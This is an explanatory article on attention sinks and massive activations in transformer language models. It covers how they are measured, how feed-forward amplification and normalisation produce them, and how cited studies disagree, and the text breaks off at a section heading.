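# Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Transformer Models

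## What are attention sinks and massive activations?

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns found in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. An attention sink is a token, usually the first one in the text or a punctuation mark, that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. A massive activation is a single number in the model's internal representation of a token that is hundreds to thousands of times larger than the numbers around it. The two tend to occur on the same tokens. Both arise during ordinary training rather than by design, in models of very different sizes and from different developers.

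Engineers have to work around attention sinks and massive activations when they compress models or run them on very long texts. Both also make work harder for interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model's parts produce its output.

### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, before every text. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta used in much of the early work, has a width of 4,096. Each place in the list is a dimension (some papers write "feature" or "channel"), and the number a token has there at a given depth in the network is an activation.

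The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Neither block replaces a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so every token has a running total, the residual stream, which each block reads from and writes to:

$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $F$ is the block and Norm is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length before it enters the block. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, which, apart from a learned scaling factor for each dimension, computes $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, where $d$ is the width and $\lVert h\rVert$ the vector's length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm because normalisation applies only to the block's input. Nothing rescales the running total, so a very large number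 added by one block stays there until another block cancels it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) identifies this design choice as the one that lets massive activations and attention sinks occur together.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B and so 1,024 in the whole model. From each token's normalised vector a head computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. The product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by a constant, is the attention logit, a raw score for how strongly $i$ should look at $j$. The softmax function turns these scores into shares, and the head's output for token $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

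$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\,v_j$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next word must not see later ones.

In this formula, each token's attention shares sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no token is useful. The first token can attend only to itself, so $A_{1,1}=1$ in every head and on every text, while all later tokens can attend to the first. A token's contribution to the output also depends on its value vector, so a token that gets 90% of a head's attention adds almost nothing if its value vector is near zero.

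The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. It projects the token's vector up to several times its width, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back down. In LLaMA-type models, the middle step multiplies two projections of the same input. After the last layer, a normalisation and one more matrix turn each vector into a prediction of the next token. Perplexity measures how bad those predictions are, so lower is better.

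To explain a particular behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that they can show to carry it out. They often begin with attention maps, which are grids of the numbers $A_{i,j}$. For example, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports a head in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, where the object of a verb attends to its verb 87% of the time. Guessing a word at a fixed distance gets 40%. A map only suggests what a head does, so the next step is usually ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and checking how the model's behaviour changes. Replacing the output with zeros removes the component's whole contribution, whereas replacing it with its average over many texts removes only the part that varies with the text. A component that outputs the same large constant on every input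 will therefore look vital under zero-ablation and irrelevant under mean-ablation.

### Measuring a sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* for initial tokens that receive a surprisingly large amount of attention regardless of their relevance. They found these tokens while investigating why models break down when only recent tokens are kept in memory. They set no threshold for how much attention makes a token a sink, and instead identified sinks by plotting LLaMA2-7B's attention logits, averaged over 256 short sentences. The plots showed that every layer after the first two attended heavily to the first token.

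Plots of that kind are hard to compare between models with hundreds of heads each. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, therefore proposed a number, now usually called the sink rate. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, take the average attention that token $k$ receives from itself and everything after it:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}$$

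Then count the fraction of heads, over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads } (l,h) \text{ with } \alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}$$

The usual setting is $k=1$ (the first token) and $\epsilon = 0.3$, with texts of 64 tokens. On such a text, a head that spread its attention evenly over every token available to it would give the first token about 0.07 on average. Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and makes the result depend less on text length, though they still fix the length when comparing models.

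By this measure, trained language models normally have sinks. The sink rate is 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B (roughly 950 of its 1,024 heads), 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Even Pythia-14M, with only 14 million parameters, has sinks. They depend little on the meaning of the text. When Gu and colleagues fed the models random strings of tokens, the rate was still 90% in LLaMA2-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B. Further training the LLaMA models as chat assistants barely changed their sink rates.

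A sink rate of 99% refers to the share of heads, not the share of attention, and a head with an attention score of 0.31 counts the same as one with 0.95. Direct measurements of attention are lower but still large. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium the first token receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended token in 76% of the combinations of head and attending token.

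The usual setting also measures attention only to position one, so a head that sends its attention to a full stop in the middle of the text does not count as a sink head. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives a second criterion that allows sinks at any position. A token counts as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average total by a large factor $\tau$, for which one earlier study used 1,000. How strict this is compared with Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 depends on the length of the text. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average total is one and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With $\tau = 1000$, no token in a 64-token text could qualify. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a token would need about a quarter of all attention, which is not far from 0.3.

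Su and colleagues add a condition, missing from both formulas, that a token with high attention is a sink only if it has little information to contribute. This matches how people use the word and excludes cases where a head attends to the first token because that token is important. The condition is much harder to measure, and in practice researchers report the threshold figure and assume the token is uninformative. The random-token results make this assumption fairly safe for the first position, but it is less safe for a full stop or an "and".

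### Measuring a massive activation

The standard definition comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state, meaning the grid of residual-stream values for all tokens at one depth. They call the definition loose, and it is. The figures show why it works anyway:

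| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51.0; 50.5; 47.1 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000 times the median. For a short sentence, the model's hidden state contains about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. In LLaMA2-13B, the second-largest activation is 781 and the third-largest is 51, so almost any cut-off would pick out the same two. The boundary is less clear in LLaMA2-7B, where the fifth-largest activation is 157, which is above 100 but only about 800 times the median. Sun, Chen and colleagues do not count it as massive.

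Massive activations appear in the same dimensions from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, the four massive activations occur in two dimensions at each of two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break. A text with no full stop or line break has only two. Their sizes hardly change either. Over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation had a standard deviation larger than its average. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in dimension 2070, from which Sun, Chen and colleagues infer that Mixtral-8x7B may have started out as a copy of Mistral-7B.

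Massive activations occur in the middle layers of the network. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, keep nearly the same value until layer 30, and then shrink away. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear in the output of layer 4.

Models differ most in which tokens carry the large values, and Sun, Chen and colleagues sort them into three classes:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token carries massive activations.
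- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first token and the first "strong" delimiter (a full stop or a line break) carry them.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur on other delimiters such as commas and on words with little meaning of their own, like "and", "from" and "of".

In LLaMA2-70B, they also appear on some numerals, such as the "2" in a date. Model size does not predict which tokens have them, since they appear on delimiters in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-70B but not in LLaMA2-13B.

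Sun, Chen and colleagues turned off the BOS token for all of these observations. When they restored it, the massive activations stayed in the same positions in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but some of them shifted onto the BOS token in Mixtral. Comparisons between papers therefore need to account for this setting.

These tokens also act as sinks. Once massive activations appear in LLaMA2-7B, attention in the following layers concentrates on exactly the two tokens that carry them. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces an eight-token example through newer models that replace most ordinary attention layers with a variant that needs less computation. The massive activations again appear on the first token and the first full stop, and tokens that are not sinks have none. One example is weak evidence, but it agrees with the earlier work. *Mind the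 Spike* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, notes that the relationship between sinks and massive activations changes with the criterion for calling an activation massive.

### Outlier features are something else

Massive activations are easily confused with the large values that engineers had already found in transformers before 2024. Engineers found those values while working on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. A common 8-bit scheme scales all values so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, then rounds them to whole numbers. If the largest value is 60, a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.42 and rounds to zero, so a single outlier can erase most of the information in the other values.

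Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, traced the failure of 8-bit models above a certain size to dimensions they called outlier features. A dimension counts as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such large values in a 2,048-token text, all in six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

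The hidden state can be viewed as a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. An outlier feature is a column in which many entries are fairly large, while a massive activation is a single enormous entry in an otherwise ordinary column. When Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the Dettmers criteria to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they found 10 and 25 outlier features respectively, and none of these contained massive activations.

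That clean separation is partly due to the definitions. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations on only two tokens, while 6% of a 4,096-token text is about 246 tokens, so massive activations alone could never bring a dimension up to the 6% threshold. The test does show that dimensions 1415 and 2533 are unremarkable for nearly all other tokens, which was not obvious beforehand. The two literatures do overlap, however. Earlier work had found an abnormally large weight at dimension 2100 in LLaMA2-13B's normalisation layers, and Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that this is one of that model's two massive dimensions.

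### How the names arose

Researchers observed most of this before they had settled terms for it. In spring 2019, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* described many GPT-2 heads that focus all their attention on the first token and called this a "null pattern". A couple of months later, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured the effect in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* and named it "null attention". In GPT-2 small, the first token of a sentence received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads. At about the same time, Clark and colleagues reported that more than half the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. They suggested that heads use it as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing.

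Research on unusually large activations developed in parallel, mostly without reference to attention. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported "outlier dimensions" in BERT, numbers 308 and 381 in the base model, where up to 95% of tokens had abnormally high values. Setting the 48 normalisation weights behind those two dimensions to zero raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 other normalisation weights gave an error of 2.31. In today's terms, these dimensions are closer to outlier features than to massive activations, because they affect nearly every token. Another group noticed in the same year that some activations near the end of GPT-2 reached 3,000. The term "attention sink" followed in 2023 and "massive activations" in 2024. The 2024 paper connected the two lines of work by showing that the huge values draw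 attention to the tokens that carry them.

From the start, researchers tended to set this attention aside. Vig and Belinkov excluded null attention from their analysis as uninformative. The visualisation paper of the same spring suggested giving models a dedicated null position, so that readers could tell null attention from real attention to the first word. Sun, Chen and colleagues wrote that attention maps dominated by a few fixed tokens may be undesirable for mechanistic interpretability. On this view, sinks and massive activations are a confound, a large, regular signal that contaminates other measurements, and the reason to understand them is to be able to subtract them.

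But 57% of a model's attention is a large share to subtract. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the overlap between attention sinks and massive activations "largely an architectural artifact" and report that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. They also find that sinks push individual heads towards nearby words, which would affect how a model processes a sentence. It is therefore unclear whether the two phenomena explain anything that models do, or whether understanding them mainly removes a source of error from studies of other mechanisms.

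## How does a token come to carry a massive activation?

The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B appear in layer 2 and fade after layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest values after every block in a range of LLaMA and Qwen models. In all of them, the values rose sharply, stayed level through many blocks, then fell abruptly.

### Injection, transport and removal

Counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately gives a 32-layer model 64 blocks. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks. A step-up block introduces the massive values, and a step-down block removes them.

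| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is even-numbered, so the injection always happens in a feed-forward block. Removal varies more, and in Qwen3-14B the only step-down block is number 79, an attention block.

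The residual stream carries the massive activations through the middle blocks. These blocks also write to the massive dimensions, but their contributions are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. The step-down blocks then output values of about the same size as the massive activations, with the opposite sign.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in networks without residual connections, where a block's output replaces its input, massive activations still emerged early but mostly did not reach later layers. But residual connections do not explain the sudden rise. In ResNet18, an image classifier with residual connections and no attention, the large values grew gradually across layers, with no clear starting point.

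### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

The sudden rise comes from the way LLaMA-type feed-forward blocks multiply two projections of the same input. For a normalised vector $\tilde h$, the block (a design called SwiGLU) computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h) \odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU returns nearly $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and nearly zero when $x$ is large and negative. The product has one entry for each intermediate unit, of which LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 per block.

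Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and compared $W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h$ before and after SiLU. For tokens that were about to receive massive activations, neither its direction nor its length changed much. For those tokens, SiLU can therefore be dropped from the formula. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to unit $i$, and $D_{k,i}$ for the weight with which unit $i$ feeds output dimension $k$. Then

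$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{k,i}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{k,i}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Each output dimension is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries. Swapping the two entries in a pair does not change their product, so only the symmetric part $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ matters. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, and the quadratic form becomes

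$$y_k \approx \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

In an ordinary dimension, no eigenvalue stands out. In a massive dimension, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ exceeds the others by orders of magnitude, and the sum reduces to a single term:

$$y_k \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and the eigenvector $s_\star$. The last step holds because RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ length $\sqrt d$, so its projection onto a unit vector is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the normalisation's learned scaling factors into the weight matrices. Their printed derivation ends in $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$, without the squares. This looks like a slip, since the previous line has the square, but it changes the size of the effect. In a model of width 4,096, a vector pointing in a random direction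 has an average $\cos^2\theta$ of $1/4096$ and produces an output of about $\lambda_\star$. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 produces $1{,}024\,\lambda_\star$, but would produce only $32\,\lambda_\star$ under the printed formula.

All the massive dimensions of a model share nearly the same $s_\star$, called the trigger direction, so a token that aligns with it activates all of them at once. The ratio between any two of their activations is fixed, because $d\cos^2\theta$ cancels and only the two eigenvalues remain. The matrices $U_k$ for these dimensions also have exceptionally large entries, but only in step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, the massive dimensions are 788, 1384 and 4062.

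The shared direction may come from a few intermediate units. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these units have unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ and that their $g_i$ and $u_i$ are almost parallel. If one such unit dominates, the main eigenvector of $g_i u_i^\top$ lies along $g_i$ for every output dimension. The unit's entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ then set the size of each massive activation.

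Massive activations also form without SwiGLU. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models the size of LLaMA2-7B from scratch on 100 billion tokens and varied the feed-forward design. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GELU, an older design without the multiplication. It was 688 when each feed-forward block was a single linear layer, and 637 when attention layers replaced all the feed-forward blocks. In the last two designs, the values built up over several layers instead of jumping in a single layer, so the quadratic amplifier explains why massive activations appear abruptly more than why they exist.

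### Why the first token triggers it

This kind of amplifier acts only on tokens that point in the right direction, and almost any token does at the start of a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position and checked for massive activations in the middle layers. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items developed them. The share ranged from 98.40% to 99.93% across seven LLaMA and Qwen models. The same items rarely developed them at later positions. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values.

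Because the first token can attend only to itself, the softmax has no effect on it and the attention block reduces to a matrix multiplication:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O^\top W_V^\top\,\tilde h_1 = M\,\tilde h_1$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The matrix $M$ is the same for every text. Any later token receives a mixture that depends on what came before it. (GPT-2 has an easier cue, because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding.)

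In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this isolation is the cause. In LLaMA2-7B, they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it and left attention for all later tokens unchanged. That token also became an attention sink. The experiment measured attention, not activations, but they found that in the same model the first token's vector grows suddenly at the layer where the sink appears, so the same process probably produces both.

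Li and colleagues also studied how isolation affects the token. Each later token averages many value vectors, which cancels much of the difference between them. On random text, the first token's attention output therefore varies far more from text to text than later tokens' outputs do. To imitate this, they took an ordinary token's attention output and multiplied its deviation from the average value vector by a constant. The larger the constant, the more attention the token drew. Multiplying the whole output by the same constant did not produce a sink, so the cue appears to be how far the output is from the average rather than its size. This also explains why a run of identical tokens can act like a first token, since averaging copies of one vector returns the same vector.

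*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as a "P0-Sink Circuit". P0 is position zero, the first token. Attention mixes nothing from other tokens into the first token, and the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers detect this unmixed vector and amplify it. In LLaMA3.1-8B without a BOS token, the first token's vector after two layers points in almost the same direction for every text.

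Peng and colleagues back this with a simple model. They assume that every value vector has length one and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common direction. If a token attends with shares $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]$$

The first token's sum of squared shares is one, the maximum, so its output should be the longest. This matches measurements in LLaMA3.1-8B, where the average output length in the first layer falls from 0.87 for the first token to 0.82 for the second and 0.59 at index 64.

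Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the feed-forward blocks detect the extra length is hard to accept, because in LLaMA3.2-1B the first token's output has length 1.04 and the second token's 1.03, yet only one of them becomes a sink. Li and colleagues' control experiment also shows that length alone does not create a sink. The model also doesn't support the claim that an unmixed output is more consistent in direction. Averaging keeps the common direction and shrinks everything else, so in this model the first token's output, which is not averaged, points least along the common direction. That agrees better with Li and colleagues' finding that the first token is an outlier.

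Neither explanation shows how thousands of different first tokens, each an outlier in its own way, end up aligned with the same trigger direction. The best clue comes from Peng and colleagues, who found that the first-token vectors already formed a cluster inside the first layer's feed-forward block once they subtracted the output of a single attention head. The clustering therefore seems to start one layer before the amplification.

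### How delimiters imitate the first token

A full stop in the middle of a text can carry a massive activation even though it can attend to everything before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that this happens because it attends mostly to itself. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm's learned scaling factors, so they are unusually long after normalisation, and in the early layers many heads give most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, whatever the context. Its attention output is then close to $M\tilde h$, as for a first token, and is increased by the same amplifier.

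Self-attention of this kind would explain why delimiters and not ordinary nouns carry massive activations. But in LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop in a text carries them, even though every full stop has the same embedding. Context must therefore also matter, in a way this account doesn't explain.

In Mistral-7B, being in the first position is not always enough to give a token massive activations. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, give an example where the first full stop has them but the first token does not. When they put a BOS token at the start, the massive activations moved from the full stop to BOS. When they inserted BOS after the full stop, both tokens had them. LLaMA2 models, by contrast, respond to the first position but not to BOS as such.

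Peng and colleagues found the same split when they measured attention. Removing BOS from Mistral-7B-v0.3 cut its sink rate from 87% to 2%. In LLaMA3.1-8B, removing it weakened sinks only in the first two layers, and from the third layer on the rate was 95% with or without BOS. They suggest, but did not test, that Mistral never learned to recognise the first position because its sliding-window attention stops tokens far into a text from attending to the first one. The vocabulary probe's 98 to 99.9% was for LLaMA and Qwen models, and given these results, Mistral-7B would probably score far lower.

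### One mechanism under several names

Other groups have examined the same feed-forward blocks and named different parts of them. Each intermediate unit has a row in $W_{\text{gate}}$, a row in $W_{\text{up}}$ and a column in $W_{\text{down}}$. Oh and colleagues feed a model the BOS token, find the units with the largest values and call their rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ "massive weights". These weights are in layer 2 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B.

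The weight rows of five such units in Llama 3 8B make up about 0.0005% of the model's weights. Setting those rows to zero raised the average perplexity on three text collections from 8.2 to 122.7, while keeping them and zeroing all the other rows in the same two matrices raised it only to 21.0. Oh and colleagues infer that training concentrates on the massive weights. A safer, narrower reading is that this one block mainly contributes massive activations. The test also relies on zero-ablation, which makes any large constant look vital.

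Mixtral-8x7B splits each feed-forward block into eight "experts" and uses two per token. In this model, the mechanism is mainly in one expert. At layer 2, the model assigns BOS almost entirely to a single expert, which it does not do in other layers.

Li and colleagues ranked the units of LLaMA2-7B's second layer by the norm of their weight rows and found a few extreme ones, which they call "super neurons". They study one of these, unit 7890, which the first token activates strongly and later tokens barely activate. Its column in $W_{\text{down}}$ is close to zero except for a few large entries, including the one for dimension 2533, which is one of the model's two massive dimensions.

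Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, also identified unit 7890, but by examining the block's input. In LLaMA3.2-1B, the first token's normalised vector has a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, while all its other values are below 2 in magnitude. When they generated random input vectors and moved the largest value in each into dimension 894, the block produced massive activations. It did not when they moved the value into dimension 0 or 1742 instead. They call dimension 894 the model's "massive activation gating channel".

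The mathematics is short. Let the gating channel $i$ have value $x$ and hold the other dimensions fixed. As $x$ grows, the gate input of unit $j$ approaches $x$ times its weight $W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}$. SiLU passes this on if the weight is positive and returns zero if it is negative. The other projection also grows in proportion to $x$, so the product grows as $x^2$:

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j, \qquad \alpha_j = W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\rVert \ \text{ if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)} > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

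where $\omega_j$ is unit $j$'s column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to length one. For dimension 894, a single column accounts for 99.98% of the total squared $\alpha_j$, so the output is essentially a multiple of that column. In LLaMA2-7B, two columns dominate, those of units 10411 and 7890.

### Where the accounts conflict

Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. They repeated the comparison for first tokens in six models. A cosine and a length ratio close to one would support the assumption:

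| Model | Gating channel | Sign of its value | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 310 | positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 717 | positive | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 894 | positive | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | negative | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | negative | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | negative | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Only LLaMA2-7B, the model on which Sun, Canziani and colleagues based their derivation, roughly satisfies the assumption. It clearly fails in the two Qwen-based models.

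The quadratic form can still hold, because both measures cover all of a block's intermediate units, while the massive dimensions depend on only a few. SiLU lowers both measures whenever it sets negative gate values to zero, but it stays close to the identity for those few units if their gates are strongly positive. Mao and colleagues' formula is also quadratic and makes no assumption about the other units. The simpler derivation is wrong about the sign of the input, though. Reversing the input vector doesn't change the output of a pure quadratic form, but with SiLU it closes the gates, so each gating channel works in one direction only.

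It is less clear whether a single dimension controls the process. Mao and colleagues overwrote dimension 894, the supposed trigger, of the first token in LLaMA3.2-1B and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer, averaged over ten sentences. With the dimension at its natural value of 8.8, the token received 89% of the attention. That share stayed the same at every setting down to −2.5, including zero, and fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. The trigger may be a direction spread over many dimensions, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose, with 894 as its largest component. Or the massive activations may have shrunk while attention stayed saturated. The experiment measured only attention, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

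In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute massive activations partly to normalisation. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear in layer 7, which they call the "Massive Emergence Layer". The RMSNorm before that layer's feed-forward block lengthens the first token's vector much more than other tokens', because the first token's large entries fall on dimensions with large learned scaling factors. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. This is compatible with the quadratic amplifier, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues count the learned factors as part of the weight matrices. In their derivation, the same effect appears as better alignment with the trigger direction.

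The claim that a massive activation arises in a single layer holds less generally. Qwen2.5-7B has two step-up blocks, in layers 4 and 5, and the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without a multiplying or GELU feed-forward block built their large values over many layers. Peng and colleagues' two-layer circuit also fits the smaller LLaMA models best. They note that Qwen3-4B forms its sink in deeper layers, and the injection comes in layer 7 in both Qwen3 models in the table of step-up blocks.

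## How do attention heads come to favour that token?

After the amplifying feed-forward block in LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has two values in the thousands and 4,094 of ordinary size. In LLaMA-type models, normalisation links these large values to attention sinks, because the heads in later layers receive only the rescaled vector.

### What normalisation does to a huge vector

Take a vector with 4,096 dimensions. One dimension holds 2,500, another holds −1,500, and each of the rest has a magnitude of about 0.2. Its length is

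$$\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{2500^2 + 1500^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2} \approx 2{,}915.5$$

The two large values account for 99.998% of the squared length. RMSNorm multiplies the vector by $\sqrt{4096}/2915.5 \approx 0.022$, so 2,500 becomes 54.9, −1,500 becomes −32.9, and 0.2 becomes 0.004.

If all 4,096 values of an ordinary token have magnitude 0.2, its length is 12.8, and RMSNorm multiplies it by 5, so every value ends up with magnitude 1. The ordinary dimensions hold most of what distinguishes one token from another, such as which word it is. After normalisation, their values are about 230 times smaller in the token with massive activations than in the ordinary token.

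The exact size of the massive activations hardly matters. A token with 2,000 and −1,200 in the same two dimensions also has 54.9 and −32.9 after normalization, because normalization keeps only the ratio between them, and the amplifier fixes that ratio. Two tokens with massive activations therefore end up with nearly the same vector, even if they are different words. In the example, even if the ordinary dimensions of two such tokens were exact opposites, the cosine between their vectors would be 0.99996.

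In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the vectors of tokens that carry massive activations before and after the step-up block. The vectors pointed in various directions before the block but in nearly the same direction after it, with cosine similarities close to one.

Normalisation also limits how large any value can be. The squares of the normalised values add up to 4,096, so none can exceed 64, however large it was before. Once a massive activation dominates the vector, making it larger changes almost nothing after normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Its largest activation reached 12,275, compared with 3,818 with weight decay, but its sink rate was lower, at 33.8% compared with 46.0%. The model was also slightly worse at predicting text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of activation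 size, but it is consistent with this limit.

### From a constant vector to a constant key

For the token in the example, nearly everything in a head's key comes from two rows of its key matrix $W_K$:

$$k = W_K^\top \tilde h \approx 54.9\,w_a - 32.9\,w_b$$

Here $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W_K$ that belong to the two massive dimensions. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the text. If all the rows had similar lengths and unrelated directions, the part of the key that comes from the ordinary dimensions would be only about 0.4% as long as the whole key. A key in LLaMA2-7B has 128 entries, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the keys of sink tokens usually vary along only one or two directions in that space.

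Each head has its own $W_K$, so the constant key differs from head to head. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector keeps its direction through the layers after the massive activations form, so the heads in those layers all receive much the same input. Training can therefore adjust each head's weights to that input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters because the same vector appears on every text, as if it were stored in the model's weights.

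Their derivation leaves out the rotary position embeddings used in LLaMA models. These rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The first token is at position zero, so its key does not rotate, but a query rotates further the later its token comes. A fixed key can keep a high score with queries thousands of tokens away only if the match lies mostly in the pairs that rotate slowly. The constant key is therefore only part of the explanation for very long texts.

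### What distinguishes a sink head

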